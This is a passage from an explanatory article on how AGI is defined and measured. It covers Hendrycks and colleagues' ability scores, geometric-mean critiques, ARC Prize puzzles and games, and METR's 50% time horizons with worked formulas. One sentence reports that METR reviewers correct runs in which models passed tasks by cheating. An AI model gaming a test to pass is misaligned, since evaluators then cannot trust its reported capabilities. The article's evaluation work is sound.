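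They applied the test to two OpenAI models:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
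| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are historical and do not describe Astra. They show fast progress in two years, but GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the first 57.

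The weights also matter for claims about agents. Planning is worth one point in the whole test, the same as musical judgement, and GPT-5 earned that point. The sample question is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend, a much shorter problem than running a software project. A model could improve a lot at long tasks without gaining a point for planning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that different graders may give different scores.

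### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Adding up the scores lets a strong ability compensate for a weak one. Fourati (2025) objects to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arguing that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning at least adequate performance in every essential ability. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so great skill in mathematics would not help someone who forgot each day what their job was.

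A geometric mean is one way to build this objection into the score. For ten abilities, it is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5's scores add up to 57 out of 100:

9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57

Their product is zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage:

9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 0

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57%, but their geometric mean is zero because the model scored zero on memory storage. One more point for memory storage would raise the total to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%.

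Fourati does not rely on the geometric mean alone. A more general formula for the average of n scores is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, and the lowest single score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati worked from an earlier GPT-5 total of 58%.)

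The criticism of simple addition is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with it. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. Fourati's replacement number is less convincing. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the product isn't zero, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. Fourati also notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but a different range of p would have produced a different figure.

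The result also depends on how abilities are divided. Suppose memory storage and retrieval, which score 0 and 4, are merged into one ability that scores 2. GPT-5 then has nine abilities and no zeros, and its geometric mean is about 54%. DeepMind's 2026 framework treats storing and retrieving information as one faculty, so there is some support for merging them.

People can also score zero on an ability. A mathematician born deaf, for example, might score zero for auditory processing. That would make her geometric mean zero and limit her ordinary total to 90%, yet few people would deny that she has general intelligence. A missing ability matters most when the work requires it and nothing can substitute for it.

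An agent's saved notes may substitute for some long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such substitutes, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that relying on a large context window takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated information. This objection is much weaker for a task that lasts an afternoon.

In the DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten faculties, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms, without combining the results into a single total. They recommend keeping the tasks unpublished, so that developers cannot train on the answers, and having outsiders audit the results.

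The framework has no pass mark for AGI. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They illustrate these levels with hypothetical systems and say that good tests are still scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social understanding.

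Being above the median in all ten faculties is a stricter standard than being typical. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would meet it. The actual share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but many ordinary people would still fall short in at least one faculty.

### Learning efficiently

According to Aguilera Briones's summary, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of performance. If one program solves a puzzle perfectly after three examples and another does so after three million, they have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent under this definition, at least for puzzles of that kind.

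ARC Prize compares AI systems with ordinary people meeting the same unfamiliar puzzles. The puzzles are easy for humans and hard to solve by memorising answers or trying every possibility. This guards against a weakness of other tests, where a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar questions. The standard is also demanding for an agent that has mastered one company's procedures, because its success there shows little about how it would cope at a new one.

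Critics reply that the puzzles may measure only skill at solving puzzles. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and people solve them easily, so a machine's failure points to a real gap in its abilities. That is a good reason to take failure seriously, but success is harder to interpret. Scores on ARC Prize's first and second sets are also not comparable, because ARC Prize made the second harder after systems had beaten the first by using huge amounts of computing power.

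The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second set. In September 2026, Astra scored almost full marks on the third set using OpenAI's own harness, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize evidently does not consider a high score enough to establish general intelligence.

### Planning and error correction as requirements

The definitions so far give little separate weight to planning and self-correction, although both are central to claims about agents. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets numerical thresholds for them. It scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten scales, including planning, memory and "self-revision". "Baby AGI" requires at least 0.7 for planning, 0.7 for memory and 0.4 for self-revision, while full AGI requires at least 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6. A full AGI must also match human professionals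 in every family of tasks, at a cost competitive with that of expert teams.

The planning score starts with how many dependent steps an agent completes in a chain in each task. If the target is 20 steps, chains of 20, 10 and 30 count as 1, 0.5 and 1, because steps beyond the target add nothing to the score. The average is 0.83. Chojecki then rescales this average between a lower anchor, such as the result of a well-tuned language model working alone, and an upper anchor, such as the result of an expert team.

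With anchors of 0.3 and 1, the agent in this example gets (0.83 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.76, and passes the planning threshold for Baby AGI. If evaluators later raise the lower anchor to 0.5 because ordinary models have improved, the same agent gets 0.67 and fails. Chojecki wants evaluators to publish the anchors and hold them fixed while they compare systems, but anyone claiming that AGI has arrived would still need to state which year's anchors they used.

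Self-revision is more demanding than self-correction. An agent that notices a wrong total and fixes it has corrected itself. To earn credit for self-revision, it has to change its own model, rules or way of working and then perform better. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds a new index, and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A frozen copy of the old system rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so Chojecki credits the new index with only 0.04, then reduces that credit according to how much of the work humans did.

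In another of Chojecki's tests, which resembles real maintenance, evaluators change the websites and software libraries that an agent uses, and the agent must keep at least 80% of its original overall score for seven days without human repairs. A company could run this test on an agent it already uses. The full scale is less practical. Its overall index is a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any weighted scale again makes the total zero, and Chojecki illustrates it only with synthetic experiments. It is not yet clear that a planning score of 0.7 marks any real change in what agents can do.

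*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) emphasises error correction even more. It defines AGI as a non-biological system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". Explanatory knowledge accounts for what people observe by proposing unobserved causes. It grows when someone makes a guess, criticises it and corrects the errors.

This definition does not compare machines with humans at any particular task. Thomas argues that prehistoric people certainly had general intelligence, so the defining features of general intelligence cannot depend on what people do today. A Stone Age hunter would be unable to do most of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition and would fail much of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because both partly measure education and familiarity with modern life.

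Thomas concludes that current language models fall outside the definition. A model's architecture and vocabulary fix the range of patterns it can represent, and training only selects among them. The model usually doesn't change in response to errors it makes after training. Engineers can widen the range by adding external memory or new modules, but Thomas credits the engineers for this. It is harder to separate the engineers' contributions from the system's when the system is an agent. Astra wrote its own software libraries during ARC Prize's games, so at least some of the additions came from the system.

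The word "unbounded" makes the definition hard to test, because an evaluator can only watch an agent explain a finite number of things. Thomas accepts that no single test can be decisive and suggests using a varied set of tests. The definition is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for, such as lasting improvement after an error, than for settling whether AGI has arrived.

### Doing without a threshold

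In an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because AI abilities will not all arrive together. Instead of relying on a definition of AGI, they would base policy on three dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They point out that a system that cannot fold clothes might not count as AGI but could still threaten national security.

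Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt later helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which does set a threshold for AGI, a score of 100%. The two positions can be reconciled, because the later paper distinguishes AGI from "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" and allows that these may arrive before AGI. For a government deciding when to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, that distinction is more relevant than the 100% threshold.

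A more philosophical version of this view holds that people disagree about AGI because they value different abilities and want different futures, so more test results would not end the disagreement. But some decisions need a yes or no answer. Microsoft and OpenAI had to know when certain contractual rights would end, and OpenAI's promise to help a rival depends on how close that rival is to building AGI. People who need a threshold can choose one for their purpose without believing that it marks a natural boundary.

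### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition matters by applying different definitions to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim reconstructs a common argument from 2023 to 2025 rather than quoting anyone. Aguilera Briones treats Levels of AGI separately from looser definitions based on task performance, and so reaches six verdicts from the evidence available in 2024 and 2025.

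| Kind of definition | What the claim needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Better results than people on tasks accepted as broad enough | Can pass |
| Paid work | Evidence that AI could replace workers across most of the economy | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | At least the Competent level | Fails: rated Emerging |
| Cognitive profile | Parity with an educated adult in all ten abilities | Fails: gaps such as memory |
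| Learning efficiency | Success at new puzzles that people find easy | Fails: best entry solved 24% |
| No threshold | Nothing would be enough | No verdict |

The claim is persuasive partly because it compares the system to a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require the system to match that adult in every ability. The claim covers only "many" tasks, and whoever makes it can choose them after seeing what the system does well. An advocate could reply that the stricter definitions require too much, since a system that does most of an educated adult's work is useful even if its memory is poor. Aguilera Briones considers this argument legitimate, but it is a case for choosing a particular definition, and its supporters should make it openly.

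Aguilera Briones selected, grouped and scored the definitions and applied them to the claim, with no independent scorers. A check with a different grouping gave a similar result, but Aguilera Briones designed that too, so the individual ratings deserve limited weight. Some of the evidence is also out of date, especially the 24% puzzle score, so the verdicts are not a reliable guide to Astra. The broader finding, that a system could meet one definition and miss another, is more secure because anyone can check it by comparing the requirements.

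### The choices a judge has to make

The right definition of AGI depends on what whoever applies it will do with the answer. An early-warning system for dangerous AI can tolerate false alarms, but a contract that transfers money when AGI arrives needs a test that gives both sides the same result. Someone deciding whether to buy an AI agent may not need the word "AGI". In every case, the person judging has to settle several points that most announcements of AGI leave open.

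The definitions differ in whether they compare a system with typical adults or with experts. Suppose an agent drafts contracts better than 95% of all adults but only 30% of contract lawyers. It would be well above the median of DeepMind's representative sample but below the median that Levels of AGI uses. A tenant with no lawyer may care about how the agent compares with typical adults, while a law firm will care about how it compares with contract lawyers.

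The judge must also decide whether to look at a system's average ability or its weakest. An agent might succeed 98% of the time at five parts of a job and 20% of the time at the sixth. Its average is 85%, but if all six parts must be right, it can complete the job at most 20% of the time. If a person takes over the sixth part, the other five scores become a much better guide. The weakest necessary ability should count most when judging a claim that agents work alone.

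The definitions also differ on whether AGI depends on what a system can do or on whether people use it. Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI once it had shown that it could do the tasks, even if laws or safety concerns kept it out of use. NFX looks instead at whether people rely on it. Capability is the better basis for claiming that AGI has arrived, since people may trust a poor system or ignore a good one. But evaluators should test capability under realistic conditions. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, yet thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best pictures.

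Finally, the judge has to choose between testing a model and testing the whole system around it. A company that buys an agent also gets its tools, notes and other software, so it should test them together. A researcher who wants to know what the model has learned has more reason to use a minimal harness. Astra's ARC Prize scores were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, so this choice can change the result substantially.

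Evaluators should make these choices before seeing any results. Otherwise, a company can pick the tasks its model does well, and a sceptic can add a requirement each time a model meets the last one. If a test turns out to be badly designed, evaluators can publish a new version for later systems and keep the old rules and results on record.

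## Measuring planning by the length of task an AI completes

The best-known evidence that agents can complete long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

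METR chose this measure because a benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, while most people know roughly what a colleague can do in two hours. The measure also specifies the tasks, the people in the comparison and the success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test starts with a set of tasks. The January 2026 version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, has a result that a program can check, and must be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair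 reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on the tasks. They get much the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and are asked to work as fast as they can. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who need two hours and eight hours, that is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

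Next, METR puts the model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a few practice tasks, and runs the model on every test task, typically six or eight times. Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating and correct those scores. The harness seems to matter less here than in Astra's puzzle games. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR tried the coding harnesses Codex and Claude Code and found no significant difference from its own.

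Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In the model that METR described in March 2026, the probability of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the probability is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four.

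Rearranging the equation gives the length of task that the model completes at any chosen success rate:

T(p) = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

T(p) is the time horizon at success rate p, where p is between 0 and 1. For the 50% horizon, the expression in brackets is 1, so T is h. For the 80% horizon, the expression is 1/4.

### A worked example

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Rounding the longer figure to 12 hours, or 720 minutes, gives the slope:

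70 = 720 × (1/4)^(1/β)

1/β = ln(720/70) / ln(4) ≈ 1.68, so β ≈ 0.59

The same curve then gives a 90% horizon:

T(0.9) = 720 × (1/9)^1.68 ≈ 18 minutes

From the same results, an advertiser could therefore say this model can do 12-hour tasks, while a cautious buyer could say it can do 18-minute tasks.

For 99% success, the formula gives a horizon of 19 seconds, but this is an extrapolation that depends almost entirely on the slope, which METR's data do not determine precisely. METR also tried a version that gave every model the same slope, and it predicted held-back results better than the other versions METR compared. In that version, Opus 4.6's horizons were roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 36 minutes for 80%. Extending that curve gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, more than six times the 19-second figure.

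A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If two tasks in every hundred were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring 99% success would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contained.

### The record from 2025 to November 2026

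The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. METR calculates each confidence interval by repeatedly redrawing tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
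|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

METR published the first four figures before it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the increase to Opus 4.6 was somewhat larger than the table shows.

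In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour. METR's original data showed the record doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Progress appears to have sped up, but the tasks had also changed. With the older, smaller suite, METR's estimate for much the same period was 165 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast but were becoming harder to measure.

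For this update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. Models are weaker at these than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful.

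Models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. A test can evidently meet that bar without being one METR would use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### What a time horizon does not measure

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon are the time a person would need for a task. They measure the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent can also run all night and still fail the task. Sequoia's investors were describing running time when they wrote that agents can work alone for hours, so a time horizon can't be used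 to confirm or refute their claim.

An AI with a long horizon can also be unreliable on shorter tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm with work of that length could find GPT-5 dependable or useless, depending on which of these tasks its work resembled, and could not predict which from the horizon alone.

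The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Using the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, where poor perception limits models. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in a visual interface. METR's author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

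In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes. But the price was not correlated with a model's chance of success, and METR's author does not know why.

The people in METR's comparison are also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their normal job. An employee who already knows the program might need only an hour for a repair that takes a newcomer four. A model with a four-hour horizon would then save that employee's firm much less than four hours on the repair.

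### How precise the figures are

Claude Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work. METR's author admits to having no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but the author still sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

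A handful of tasks can change a result a lot. Excluding the tasks METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from a few AI research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

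The curve can also give a model a longer 50% horizon for failing easy tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy, which made the curve slope more gently and stay above 50% up to longer task lengths. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

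The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. A task that researchers guess takes eight hours might take anywhere from two to 32. METR thinks that allowing for this noise could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though it stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

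METR responds to all of these problems by arguing that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so misjudging some of them by a factor of two or three barely changes the slope of a line drawn through years of results. An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

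ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. That would make the long tasks appear too short relative to the easy ones, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons grow.

A doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts the early versions of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth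 since 2023 may come from models moving through the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

Time-horizon estimates depend heavily on the tasks used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's estimate of a little over four months since 2023. The two benchmarks therefore give similar rates of progress but very different estimates of current ability, which anyone claiming that AGI has already arrived needs to know.

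### Too few long tasks, and tasks that are too tidy

Good models can now complete most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to produce. Someone has to invent a problem that takes a professional several days and that a program can mark, then pay several professionals to attempt it. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* says that several researcher-years went into collecting human completion times for two of METR's task collections, and those are still incomplete.

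METR accepts the criticism. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says longer tasks had become necessary, and the November suite includes some that would take people far longer than the old ones. But Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. If these are as rough as METR's earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could take a person only ten.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Engineers and business people repost the graph constantly, often to make that suggestion.

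METR generally concedes much of this in its replies to critics. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work, which usually involves other people and is not marked automatically. The original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's author adds that the problem is hard to avoid, because any task that a program can mark can also be used to train a model, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks. To avoid overstating what the models can do, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

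METR defends the trend on the grounds that it has found similar exponential growth in other subjects. This is a fair defence of the graph as a record of how fast models are improving, but it does not answer Witkin's objection when someone uses the latest point as evidence that agents can already do a person's job. Naam (2026) raises the same objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where the horizons on staff's own work are far shorter.

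### Whether finishing a long task requires a plan

A time horizon depends on whether a model finishes its tasks, regardless of how. METR's long tasks have steps that depend on one another, but such steps don't always require much planning.

Two jobs that would each take a programmer three eight-hour days both count as 24-hour tasks, even if one requires much more planning. Suppose the first is to make an old program run on a new operating system, with 400 tests to show what still fails. An agent can run the tests, repair the first failure, and repeat until nothing fails. The second is to design a hospital's booking system. If, on the first morning, the agent chooses a poor way to store appointments, the mistake may not appear until the third day, when two departments need to share a room. An agent that never plans beyond its next step could well finish the first job but would probably fail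 the second.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far an agent could get by working one step at a time. If it gets each step right with probability q, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 693 steps. If the first agent gets tests that let it catch and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its uncorrected errors fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete rises tenfold, although its planning has not improved.

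METR's results do not quite fit a steady rate of mistakes, which would make the 80% horizon about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but METR's curve gives 70 minutes. Two possible explanations are that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest, and that failures on easy tasks distort the curve. When METR removed those failures, the 50% horizon was nine hours. A steady rate of mistakes would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, much closer to the "over 2 hours" METR found. The shape of the curve therefore does not show whether planning or plain accuracy limits the models.

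*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* labelled METR's tasks with yes-or-no features taken from popular theories about what AI finds hard, and found little signal. The author suggests that the labels may have been too crude.

Some of the most impressive long projects give the agent unusually good feedback. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. The agent has to sustain its work and organise a large program of its own, but someone else has already decided what the program should do. If the agent can compare its output with the original's, it can check after each change whether that part is right. METR's task of designing a new AI test is shorter but gives the agent much less to check its work against, and models did far worse at it.

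Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning from execution in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models the plan. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them at every turn which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models that reasoned before answering could carry out much longer tasks. A model can therefore complete much longer tasks without planning any better.

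In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported a similar weakness in reasoning models tested on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. The models did well with small stacks and then failed completely as the stacks grew. They failed at about the same size even when given a correct procedure, so not knowing the procedure can't have been the main problem.

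Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the larger puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. When asked for a short program to generate the moves, models did well on sizes they had previously failed. Such a program is a complete plan, so the models could state the plan even when they could not write out every move. But this is weak evidence that the models can plan, because the solution appears in many programming textbooks and a model may have recalled it.

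These experiments used models from 2025 and very simple tasks. They show that execution can fail even when the plan is good, but they don't measure how well an agent can plan an unfamiliar project. To test that, an evaluator could ask an agent and an experienced engineer to write separate plans for the same 100 projects, then have a second agent carry out both sets without access to the final tests. If the second agent completed 70 projects using the engineer's plans and only 40 using the first agent's, the difference would be due to planning.

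## Testing whether an agent retains what it has learned

An agent with a good plan can still fail because it loses track of something it learned along the way. People call the missing ability "memory", but the word covers several abilities that need separate tests.

The checkout repair involves three of them: taking the shop's ban on changing the order format into account while it is in the context window, remembering the ban after compaction, and applying lessons from the first repair when a similar fault appears a month later.

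Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, survey 1,547 papers on agents and object that researchers often conflate these abilities. A model with a huge context window can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent can also complete a very long task with a small window if its harness keeps summarising the record, though the summaries may omit an important detail. The size of the window is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will remember next week what it learned today.

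The main definitions of AGI require different amounts of memory:

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Learning to solve new kinds of problem, with no rule on how long the learning lasts |
| OpenAI's charter | Whatever memory most paid work needs |
| Levels of AGI | Learning new skills, as one of many tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Working memory during a task and storage that lasts; a long context window does not count as storage |
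| Burnell and colleagues | Learning and remembering, by any mechanism; no pass mark |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person |
| Sequoia | Keeping track during a task; nothing about later tasks |

OpenAI's charter does not mention memory, but a system that outperforms humans at most paid work would need lasting memory or a good substitute for it. A payroll clerk who needed retraining every morning, for example, would not keep the job. Sequoia's definition is easier to meet, because an agent can figure something out even if it later forgets it.

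### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's third set of puzzles tests whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules and go on using them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The first level is easy. Later levels combine rules that the player had to discover in earlier ones, so a player who forgets what a switch did in level two may get stuck in level five.

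ARC Prize made 25 of the games public. It keeps 55 hidden for testing companies' models and another 55 hidden for its own competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that everyone who tried a game solved it.

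The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who finished it and finds the median number of actions, h. If an AI system finishes in a actions, its score for the level is:

S = (h/a)²

ARC Prize caps the score for each level slightly above 100%, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. If the median person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. With 100 actions it would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a system at five times the human median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

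Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score, so the score measures how much experience of a game the system needs rather than how much computation it uses. The baseline is higher than ordinary human performance because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

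When ARC Prize published the benchmark in March 2026, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### What changed between Astra's two runs

By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, although it had already completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

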